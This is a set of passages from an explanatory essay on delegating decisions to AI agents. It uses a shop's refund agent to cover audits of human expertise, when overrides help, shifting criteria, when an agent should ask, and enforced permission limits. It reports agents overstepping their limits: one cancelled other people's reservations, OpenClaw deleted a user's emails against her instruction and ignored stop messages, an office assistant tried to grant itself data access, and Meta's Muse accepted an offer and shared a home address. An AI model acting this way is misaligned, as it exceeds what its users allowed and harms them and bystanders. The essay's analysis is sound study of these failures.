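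But the agent's own messages complicate this account. It told Bird that the software had no checks on "cancelling other people's reservations", and it later called the gap a security bug. At least by the time it wrote this, it had the facts that the places belonged to other people and that the software should have protected them. It had no instruction about how much those facts should count, and it did not give them the weight that most people would. Telling an agent more about a case will not help if it already has the relevant fact and gives it no weight.

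The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow, a technology journalist, now ends every instruction to an agent by telling it to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is a sensible way to cover bystanders and permission without listing them. Either condition would have ruled out the cancellation, provided the agent still had the instruction at that point and followed it.

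### Instructions that go out of date or disappear

Circumstances can change during a long run. Suppose the manager tells her agent on Monday to refuse refunds on used kettles, and on Wednesday the manufacturer recalls one model because it can catch fire. She would now refund every kettle of that model, used or not, but the agent may still be following Monday's instruction, which matched her intent when she wrote it. The recall notice is public, but an agent that reads only order records will not see it. With more care, she could have included the lost vanload in her instructions, but on Monday she could not have included a recall that had not happened yet.

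An instruction can also disappear while it is still valid. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, gave OpenClaw access to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot of the chat shows her asking at 6.00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop at 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03 while it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. It had deleted hundreds of messages by then, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

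Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the user's instructions, the emails the agent has read and the results of each step all go into that window. When it is nearly full, the software compacts it by replacing the older text with a shorter summary, which has to leave some things out. If the summary keeps "sort this inbox and find what to delete" but drops the condition about waiting, the agent continues the task with no instruction to wait. Yue said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction.

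That difference between the two inboxes is the best evidence for her explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Yue had tried to remove every line telling the agent to "be proactive" from its settings files, and when another user suggested those lines as a possible cause, she replied that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out yet. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she confronted the agent afterwards, it said it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That answer is weak evidence either way, even though it seems to contradict her account, because a language model accused of breaking an instruction can produce a fitting apology whether or not the instruction was in its context window when it acted.

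Compaction of her original instruction cannot by itself explain why the agent went on after the stop messages, because those messages were new. Perhaps the software held them back until the agent had finished its current run of steps, or perhaps the agent read them and continued. Only a log of what the model received at each step could show which happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the compaction explanation to Yue, while Huang's essay treats it as established. The explanation is better described as the probable diagnosis of an expert who was there, without independent confirmation.

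The uncertainty about why the instruction failed makes only a limited difference to the manager. If compaction removed the instruction, the software should keep such instructions where no summary can alter or remove them. If the agent had the instruction and ignored it, safer storage would not have saved the emails. In either case, an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, as Yan (2026) remarks of this case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A trial on 50 refunds is also poor evidence about how the agent will handle request number 9,000, because the trial may end long before the context window fills.

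### Testing whether a person knows more than the record

A person who checks the machine's decisions can supply some of the information it lacks. But people also think they know things when they don't, so it would help to be able to tell from their decisions whether they add any real information to a case. The obvious test, comparing their accuracy with the machine's, can give the wrong answer.

Alur, Laine and colleagues proposed a better test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). They group cases with the same recorded facts, which the algorithm cannot distinguish, and check whether the expert's decisions still predict the outcome within each group. If the cases she would accept turn out better than the ones she would reject, she must be using information outside the record.

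Suppose 200 customers say their parcels never came, and their requests are identical in every recorded respect. The agent pays them all. Before the courier investigates, three managers each say which requests they would pay. The courier then finds that 140 of the claims are genuine and 60 are false.

| Who decides | Would pay | Genuine among those | Would refuse | Genuine among those | Correct decisions |
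|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 200 | 140 (70%) | 0 | – | 140 (70%) |
| Informed manager | 120 | 108 (90%) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 156 (78%) |
| Guessing manager | 120 | 84 (70%) | 80 | 56 (70%) | 108 (54%) |
| Informed but strict manager | 60 | 57 (95%) | 140 | 83 (59%) | 114 (57%) |

The guessing manager's decisions carry no information, because 70% of claims are genuine both among those she would pay and among those she would refuse. The informed manager knows something, and she is right more often than the agent. The strict manager is right only 57% of the time, compared with the agent's 70%, so a shop that looked only at accuracy would stop consulting her. But she has knowledge that the agent lacks, even though she uses it badly when she has to make the final decision. The 140 claims she would refuse include 57 of the 60 false ones, so the shop could ask the courier to investigate those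 140 first and pay the 60 claims she would approve.

Real samples are noisy, so Alur and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the expert's decision and the outcome are independent, given the recorded facts. The researchers pair up cases with identical or nearly identical records and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions. They then recalculate how well the decisions fit the outcomes, and repeat the swapping and recalculation many times. Swapping should usually make the fit worse if the expert knows something relevant that the record lacks; otherwise, her real decisions should fit about as well as the shuffled ones. If 9 of 999 shuffles fit at least as well as the real decisions, the p-value is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.01, which is strong evidence that her decisions contain information missing from the record.

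They tried the test on doctors' decisions to admit or send home emergency-department patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals have a standard screening score for these patients. The doctors passed the test, so their decisions reflected something the score did not include, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. The doctors resembled the strict manager more than the informed one.

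In a second paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah used the same idea to find where human judgement is useful. In reading X-rays, human judgement could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance.

The test has limits that matter for refunds. Exact matches are rare, and if the pairs are only roughly alike, a manager can pass by noticing a recorded difference that the matching ignored. A manager may also fail only because there were too few pairs. Most importantly, the test works only if somebody learns the outcome. In the example the courier settled every claim, but a shop that refuses a request usually never finds out whether the customer was honest. When the right answer is the manager's own policy, as with patience for a regular customer, there is no separate outcome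 for her decisions to predict.

### Why some overrides help and most do not

People who know something the machine does not may still override it badly, and findings from before language-model agents seem at first to conflict on how often people override well. The most encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. A technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and checked whether workers had treated the wrong ones differently.

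Workers were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they could check a score against the caller's account and the family's history in county records. The study did not measure whether children were safer when workers departed from wrong scores.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) reached a less flattering conclusion about managers in *Discretion in Hiring*. They studied 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who more often passed over a green candidate for a yellow one had hires who left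 sooner. If they had made these exceptions because they noticed something valuable in interviews, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

A manager might have chosen someone likely to leave sooner because that person would do better work. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for some of the employees and found no sign of this trade-off.

Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see an algorithm's recommendation, but no one can observe whether a defendant they detain would have misbehaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated these unseen outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges released many more people than others. They found that 90%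 of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people override wrong scores more often than right ones, while the other two studies measured whether overriding improves results overall. A person can override a larger share of the wrong scores than of the right ones and still not improve results, because a good algorithm produces so many more right scores that the errors she introduces can outnumber the ones she corrects.

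The refund example shows how large the effect is. The agent gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If the manager reviews them all and overrides half of the wrong decisions but only 5% of the right ones, she is very good at telling them apart, since she is ten times as likely to override an error as a correct decision. She fixes 200 errors but also overturns 480 of the 9,600 correct decisions, so the shop ends up with 680 wrong decisions instead of 400. Fewer than three in ten of her overrides are right.

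If the machine's error rate is e, and a person overrides a share a of its errors and a share b of its correct decisions, her overrides reduce the number of errors only if e·a is greater than (1 − e)·b. At an error rate of 4%, a has to be more than 24 times b. If the agent got 30% wrong, a little over 2.3 times would be enough, and the same manager, overriding at the same rates, would fix 1,500 errors and create 350. (This counts both kinds of wrong refund decision as equally bad.) The Allegheny researchers studied how people responded to scores known to be wrong, where departing from the score is likely to help. The hiring managers and most of the judges were departing from predictions that were usually better than their own.

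Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reported in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. An override is still justified when the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

The quality of the person's information matters as well as the error rate. The hotline workers could compare the score with records about the same family. An interviewer often has little more than an impression, which can feel just as much like knowledge. Angelova and colleagues found evidence of this distinction among judges, though it is only suggestive. The judges who beat the algorithm seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. If so, that would explain how judges who saw the same recommendations could perform so differently.

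In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. For some products, the participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They should have moved well away from the algorithm's predictions for those products and stayed close to them for the rest. Instead, they tended to combine their own estimate with the algorithm's in much the same proportion every time. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had useful information and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

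The same habit can therefore cause both too much deference and too much interference. Asking reviewers to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one of these failures but increase the other. Even reviewers who know an action's context may not refuse it. In Yan's 2026 experiment with a simulated agent, people approved many actions that went beyond the task they had been given to supervise.

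Balakrishnan and colleagues had more success when they helped participants see what they knew that the algorithm didn't. Telling participants which facts the algorithm had used reduced prediction error by 25%. In another experiment, encouraging them to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for what they privately knew, instead of averaging it with their own, reduced error by 34%. Predicting sales for an online study is more clear-cut than settling a dispute over a coat, and participants had no reputation or regular customers to protect, but the method carries over easily. The shop could show the manager which facts the agent used for each refund and ask her to name the fact it lacked before she overrides its decision. She could cite the van being lost that week, but not a feeling that the customer sounds dishonest, unless her past decisions had passed a test like the one Alur and colleagues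 devised.

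## How people state what they want

The manager could avoid some overrides by telling the agent more at the start. Her first instruction might be "refund genuine complaints", but that doesn't settle whether to refund a customer who sincerely dislikes the colour of a coat, or one who exaggerates a real fault. However carefully she drafts, she can't write out everything the phrase means before the run begins, because she won't decide some of it until a request forces her to.

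### Standards that change as people judge

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this effect criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers check a language model's output automatically. The developer accepts, edits or adds criteria in ordinary words, and a model writes several candidate checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

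Nine practitioners with experience of building such systems used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Most of them checked a model that had to pick out up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each one. At least five changed their criteria while marking. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants first required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, and marked an output bad for a single exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant, who had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

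People need criteria to judge cases, but they revise those criteria as they judge. Even people who marked outputs before setting criteria revised their criteria as they marked more. One participant twice gave an output a bad mark only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Such marks look consistent but record a standard that the person no longer holds.

Todd Kulesza and colleagues had described a similar effect, "concept evolution", in 2014 in people who label examples for a classifier. Shankar and colleagues went further and suspected that criteria may never settle, because they depend on the outputs a person sees. Their study could not show this, since only three participants went back for a second round. It also did not measure whether the later criteria were better than earlier ones.

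In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services to write criteria for a model's answers to questions about diet or algebra. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the question, then revised or added to them after reading three answers. Both experts and lay users wrote about as many criteria in the second round as in the first. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them.

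Other additions are harder to interpret. After seeing an answer that began with its verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian wrote that answers should give the verdict right away. She may have recognised a good idea or just adopted what she saw. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some of the change is overfitting, which means fitting a standard too closely to a few examples. They had no comparison group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing any answers, so they can't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of more time.

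Drift is not a good reason to let the machine write the criteria instead. In the same study, the language models mostly restated the question or described what was already in the answers, and only the people added criteria about missing or wrong information. Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with a fully automatic predecessor. On a set of product descriptions, EvalGen used four checks based on criteria a person chose and caught 73% of the bad descriptions. The automatic tool used nine checks and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a set of medical summaries, the two tools caught the same share of bad outputs. The researchers chose the criteria and also decided which outputs were bad, so the comparison probably overstates how much human input helped.

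### Learning or inconsistency

If the manager refuses a request on Monday but would pay it two weeks later, she may have learned something about what she wants, or she may just have been tired on Monday. The copy of her judgement should change in the first case but not the second.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found that researchers can be inconsistent when they rate the same idea twice. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without telling them it would return. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is small enough to be chance. Individual ratings moved much more, and the agreement between a person's two ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean no change. Zhang, Wang and Chen calculated that one person's rating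 would have to move by more than 4.4 points to be confident that the person's view had changed.

Yet the researchers gave about the same relative weight to originality, clarity and the other qualities on both occasions. They seem to have applied a stable policy inconsistently, as Goldberg's psychologists did. Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic idea selector to the first ratings, but its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. A single changed decision is therefore very weak evidence of learning. This does not refute the EvalGen study, whose participants judged many outputs of one kind and could often explain what had changed their minds.

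People's standards can also shift predictably without anyone learning anything. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning people nor paying them to stay consistent prevented the shift. When people judged whether research proposals were ethical, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical ones became rare. When the researchers made blue dots more common, participants' concept of blue narrowed.

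A refund agent changes the mix of cases the manager sees, so it could cause either shift. If it rejects the false claims and shows her a sample of the rest, she may start to see dishonesty in requests she would have paid in the spring. If it sends her only suspicious requests, she may become too forgiving.

The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments in which the result depended on whether people learned if their answers were right. People tended to widen their concept without feedback and to miss the rare cases with it. In some more realistic tasks, such as spotting hazards on a road, withholding feedback did not reliably widen the concept. The manager rarely learns whether a customer she refused was honest, so she works mostly without feedback.

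Showing her old requests again can help separate these explanations. Suppose she decides 50 requests, and two weeks later the shop mixes the same 50 in with new ones and hides her earlier answers. She changes her mind about 10. If five go from "refuse" to "pay" and five go the other way, and the ten requests have nothing in common, she is probably inconsistent. If nine of the ten go from "refuse" to "pay", chance is a poor explanation, since ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time.

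If the nine all involve missing tags, and she can say why she now forgives a missing tag, she has probably learned something. Her reason should predict her decisions on requests she has not seen, and she should keep her new answers when she reviews the old requests a third time. Correct predictions would also be evidence against overfitting, because a rule that only fitted the old requests would do badly on new ones. If she has become more lenient about everything and cannot say why, the recent mix of requests is more likely the cause, and her answers should move back when the old mix returns.

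### Refining a definition with borderline cases

Since people discover their standards by judging cases, a tool can help them by choosing which cases they judge. Agile Deliberation, a system from Google and the University of Washington, does this for people who want to sort images. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) based it on interviews with five professional content moderators and on 20 definitions that moderators had written at work. The moderators found it easy to outline a concept but slow and frustrating to find images to test the outline.

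The system works in four steps, which the paper illustrates with "healthy food":

1. A language model splits the concept into at most three parts. For each part it proposes kinds of image that might belong, such as fresh fruit, and kinds that might not, such as fried fast food. The user looks at examples and decides which kinds to include, exclude or drop. The result is the first written definition, which a model that reads both text and images uses to sort the collection.
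2. The system looks for images near the edge of the definition. A language model writes searches such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", and the system groups the images it finds by what they have in common. It favours groups that have produced useful corrections before, but also tries groups it has rarely shown. From the chosen group it picks a few images that raise one question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may have.
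3. The user marks each image as in or out. Where the user and the model disagree, the user adds a short reason, for example that there is too much cream on this salad but a light drizzle would be fine.
4. A language model uses the reasons to write several new definitions. The system tests each of them on every image the user has marked so far and keeps the best. The user can edit it before the next round of borderline images.

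The last step selects the candidate definition with the highest F1 score: d_{t+1} = arg max_{d′ ∈ C_t} F1(f_d′, L_t). C_t is the set of new definitions written in round t, L_t is the set of all the user's labels so far, and f_d′ is the classifier that results from giving the model the definition d′. As before, F1 combines precision and recall.

Suppose the manager has labeled 40 requests, 20 of them as genuine. One candidate definition accepts 18 of the genuine requests and 6 of the others, for an F1 of 0.82. A stricter one accepts 15 genuine requests and 1 other, for an F1 of 0.83. The stricter definition has the higher F1, although it rejects five genuine requests instead of two. The manager might well prefer the other definition, so it makes sense to show her both.

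The formula also gives labels from the first round the same weight as labels from the last. If her standard has changed, her old labels pull the definition back towards her earlier standard. She needs to be able to revise those labels, as EvalGen's users could.

The system looks for borderline images by meaning, whereas many labelling tools pick the images the model is least sure about. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues chose this approach because such models can be confident about images that people find ambiguous, and unsure about images that people find clear.

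They tested the system in 18 sessions of an hour and a half each. Nine people without professional moderation experience took part, and each did one session with Agile Deliberation and another, on a different concept, with an ordinary image search and a prompt to edit by hand. So only nine of the sessions used the new system. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. At the end of a session, the participant marked 200 new images, which served as the answer key. These are the average scores for the people who used Agile Deliberation:

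| Concept | Definition | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Short description only | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Paid to play | Automatic decomposition | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Healthy food | Short description only | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Healthy food | Automatic decomposition | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

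The zero-shot baseline gives the model only the short description, with no examples or further explanation. In automatic decomposition, a language model expands the description without asking the user anything. The paper reports that Agile Deliberation raised F1 by 10.5 percentage points over the zero-shot baseline and 7.5 over automatic decomposition (0.105 and 0.075 on the table's scale), though the averages in the table put the second gain at 7. The gains came from higher precision. The short descriptions let in far too many images, and the refined definitions excluded most of the unwanted ones, along with some that the participants wanted.

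Nine people were divided between two concepts, so each average comes from four or five people, and one unusual participant could change it considerably. The comparison with manual editing is even weaker because, on the healthy food concept, the people who edited by hand started with an F1 of 0.82 and had much less room to improve than the people who used Agile Deliberation, who started at 0.48. The manual editors' score then fell slightly, to 0.79. The study also did not test the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear how much the borderline images contributed.

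Another difficulty is that participants marked the 200 images in the answer key after spending 45 minutes working on a definition. If the session changed what they meant by healthy food, F1 would rise partly because they had moved towards the definition. They may have wanted this from the exercise, but the scores do not distinguish it from a machine that has learned to follow a fixed intent.

The participants' behavior and comments support the basic idea more directly. Those who searched by hand made 7.3 searches on average and often kept to one kind of unclear case, such as healthy food served with something fried. One said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". With Agile Deliberation, people saw unclear cases they had not thought of, such as pictures of a dish still being prepared, and all nine preferred it. The definitions also raised F1 by 5 to 10 points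 on two smaller models from another company, so a person's work on a definition can carry over when the model changes.

More exact wording does not always make judgements more consistent. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes a criterion that strict annotators applied only to verifiable proof, while permissive annotators also applied it to less explicit signals. Experts split the criterion in two, but some of the inconsistency moved to other criteria, and the stricter of the two new criteria applied to only 1.8% of the texts.

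A tool can also read the cases first and propose criteria from them. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people who used one such tool, Attune, checked its criteria against a few records, judged them complete and seldom deleted any. They may have been wrong about completeness, as were the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who believed they had found nearly everything. People judge completeness by what comes to mind, and a sensible list makes it harder to think of what is missing.

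### Choosing a plan and changing it

An agent can use a definition to recognise genuine requests, but it also needs to know how to handle them. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, proposes a way to delegate the handling, based on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know what to do because they have practised it. The coach can also change a detail for the occasion.

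In the same way, a person and a machine can share a set of named plans, each made up of smaller tasks. The person can call a plan, set a goal, or require or forbid a particular step, and the machine works out the rest within those limits. The shop might have a plan called "damaged in transit", in which the agent checks the delivery date, examines the photographs, asks the courier for a report and then pays or refuses. For the week of the lost vanload, the manager could call a similar plan for missing parcels and tell the agent to skip the courier's report, without having to describe the whole procedure again.

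Miller and Parasuraman saw that leaving more detail to the machine reduces a person's work but makes the machine's actions harder to predict. A playbook lets the person choose how much to specify each time. They might use a familiar plan unchanged on an ordinary day, but go through its steps during a product recall.

Current agents often write a new plan for each task and show it to the user. When Google introduced its Deep Research agent in 2024, for example, users could revise the research plan before the agent began. Writing a new plan each time is more flexible than using a playbook, because nobody has to prepare the plan in advance. But the manager has to predict a new plan's effects from its wording, whereas she knows how a named plan turned out last time. Saving a plan that worked, with her changes, would give her some of both advantages.

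An editable plan helps people correct only what it states. "Check each request against the returns policy" is a reasonable step that she would probably approve, but it doesn't show that the agent counts the 30 days from purchase. The plan would be much more useful if it stated how the agent reads each clause and how many requests depend on that reading. She would stop to check a line like "Count 30 days from purchase; counting from delivery would change 300 decisions."

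### When the machine should ask about the rule

Sometimes the agent can tell that a clause is unclear. Suppose a policy excludes "sale items", and the agent does not know whether this covers goods bought with a discount code. In the next batch of 10,000 requests, 600 depend on the answer. The agent's best guess has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, and each wrong decision costs the shop £50. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 600 × £50, or £9,000, while asking the manager would take a few minutes of their time. The £9,000 is an average, since the shop loses nothing if the guess is right and £30,000 if it is wrong.

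In general, if a guess has probability p of being wrong and a wrong guess loses L in each of n cases, the expected loss is p·n·L. The agent should ask when this is more than the cost of asking. The manager's answer may also be wrong, perhaps because she hasn't thought about discount codes before. If the probability of that is q, asking reduces the expected loss by (p − q)·n·L, which is still £6,000 when q is 0.1.

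A question about a rule is so valuable because one answer can settle many cases. If the agent sent the manager each doubtful request separately, she would settle the same point 600 times, which at 3 minutes each would take 30 hours. For the same reason, the question the agent is least sure about is not necessarily the best one to ask. Suppose it has an even chance of being wrong about gifts returned without a receipt, which account for 40 requests, and about engraved goods, which account for 3. Those questions are worth £1,000 and £75, far less than the one about discount codes, though the agent is less sure of the answers. The manager will answer only a limited number of questions carefully, so the agent should ask the most valuable ones first and use a default for the rest.

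The agent's estimate of p may be poor, but it can find n by applying both readings of the clause to all the records and counting the requests that come out differently. With 600 such requests, the expected loss would be £300 even if the chance of a wrong guess were only 1%. If the count is zero, asking her about the clause wastes her time, even though the clause may be unclear.

A misreading is more dangerous when the agent does not notice it, as with the 30 days. The shop could have several models interpret the policy separately and compare their decisions on the same requests. If the models disagree on a large group of requests, that points to a question worth asking. But if they all make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it, and the manager will discover it only by looking at decisions.

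The evidence on criteria drift also suggests that the agent should show her two or three of the actual requests when it asks a question such as "Does 'sale items' include goods bought with a discount code?" She is then more likely to notice what she really thinks, for example that a welcome discount for new customers is different from a clearance price, than if she gives a quick answer in the abstract. The agent should also ask for her reason, which may settle the next unclear clause without another question.

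### From a phrase to a usable instruction

After judging some borderline requests and answering a few questions, the manager can turn "refund genuine complaints" into something like this:

- The goal is to keep honest customers by refunding them when goods arrive late, damaged or faulty, or do not arrive, and when they return unworn goods in time.
- The 30 days run from delivery, because customers need time to try things on. We ask for tags because a missing tag usually means that someone has worn the item. We exclude clearance goods because we cannot sell them again, so the exclusion does not cover goods bought with a welcome discount.
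- Send money only to the card used for the purchase. Do not close accounts, and do not accuse a customer of lying.
- Pay for a coat that comes back after 20 days without tags if it belongs to the batch that left the warehouse without them. Refuse the same coat if the cuffs are worn. Pay for a kettle that leaked on first use, but refuse one that the customer has dropped.
- If these instructions do not settle a request for £30 or less, pay it. Leave larger ones for me, and do not write to the customer in the meantime.

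The reasons are important because they help the agent handle cases that the rules get wrong, such as the coats that never had tags. But the constraints should hold even when the agent thinks it has found a good reason to break them, so she also needs standing rules that the software enforces.

The examples come in pairs that differ in one important respect, which shows the agent where she draws the line. A pristine coat and a coat in shreds would be easier to classify, but the agent would learn almost nothing from them. She should also leave some of the requests she has already decided out of the instructions and use them to test the agent. If it handles the examples well but the held-back requests badly, it hasn't learned where the line is.

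The default depends on which mistake she minds more. Suppose wrongly paying a £30 claim costs the shop £30, and wrongly refusing an honest customer costs £90 in lost future business. If g is the probability that the claim is genuine, paying is cheaper on average when (1 − g) × 30 is less than g × 90, or when g is above 0.25. She should then pay many small claims that she thinks are probably false. If that seems wrong to her, either her estimate of the lost business is too high or she cares about something besides money, such as not rewarding lies, which the instruction should include.

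## How permission limits are set and enforced

The manager can put the rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase in the agent's instructions, or the shop's payment system can enforce it. The agent will usually follow the instruction, but it may misread it, lose it during a long run (as Summer Yue thinks her email agent did) or conclude that an unusual case deserves an exception. If the payment system rejects every card number except the one on the order, a refund to any other card will fail regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

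The payment system's check is an enforced limit, unlike the sentence in her instructions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes enforced limits for Codex, the company's programming agent. The operating system confines Codex to a sandbox, usually the folder it is working in, and network access is off by default. A separate approval policy sets when Codex must ask before acting.

Software can enforce a limit only if it can check whether an action breaks that limit. A simple program can compare two card numbers, but it can't tell whether a letter accuses a customer of lying. A rule against such accusations has to stay in the instructions or be checked by a second model that reads the letters before they are sent.

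The limit also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends giving the agent its own identity with no power to grant access, so that the application holding the data blocks any attempt to do so, however good the agent's reason sounds. In the shop, the payment system should hold the rule about cards, and the agent should be unable to edit it.

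### From a person's choice to a refused action

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe three steps in setting and enforcing a permission. A person specifies what the agent may do, the system translates this into an internal policy, and something enforces the policy while the agent works. The manager might choose "ask me about refunds over £50". The software turns this into a condition on a number in its records, and the payment service checks the condition before paying. The translation can fail even if the other two steps work. If the condition compares £50 with the price of the coat and leaves out the postage, the payment service will enforce the wrong limit every time.

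Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that researchers and developers proposed between 2024 and 2026 for letting each user set permissions. Six let the user write the policy in ordinary language. Five predict a policy from the request or its context without asking the user. Others offer structured rules or fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", and one lets users write program code. Twelve enforce the policy deterministically, either with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time or by asking the user to decide.

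They found that these proposals have three common aims: to demand little work from the user, to state the policy in a formal language with an exact meaning, and to enforce it deterministically. None of the 21 fully achieves all three. Eleven state the policy formally, but nobody has proved that the enforcement code in any of them does what the policy requires. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. With either of those two, the manager who hears of a kettle recall on Wednesday would have to stop the whole run to change what she allowed on Monday.

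Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most let users change permissions over time, but they tended to offer either frequent approval prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval", and its log marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, but users of that setting would reasonably have expected a prompt.

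Michael and Roesner found different gaps in the other products. In Claude Cowork, which works on a user's files, they found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an existing session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex let users switch automatic review on or off, but only for all tools at once. Michael and Roesner could observe these closed products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

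Yan's prototype uses a language model for the translation step. A person sets a rule about a consequence, such as deleting something, and the model reads each software tool's name, description and input format to decide whether the tool has that consequence. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model matched human labellers on the main action 90% of the time and on the full set of action labels 69% of the time. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%.

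Yan chose many of these tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the model may do better on an ordinary selection. Even so, Yan concluded that the model was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. If the manager's agent uses only a dozen tools, somebody can sort them by hand in an afternoon instead of relying on the model.

### When "always" covers more than the user meant

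In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and replied "Yep, I'm here!" when the man arrived late at night (Associated Press, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

He first objected that he had never approved any of this, but then went through the records with Meta. Muse had earlier asked him for permission to message buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always", according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* on the Czech site SMARTmania. The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting any offer. Mint reports that Meta found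 no breach of its privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

Robb's complaint and Meta's finding are compatible. The permission covered an action, sending messages, but Robb was thinking about consequences, such as agreeing to a price or telling a stranger where he lives, and a single message can have both.

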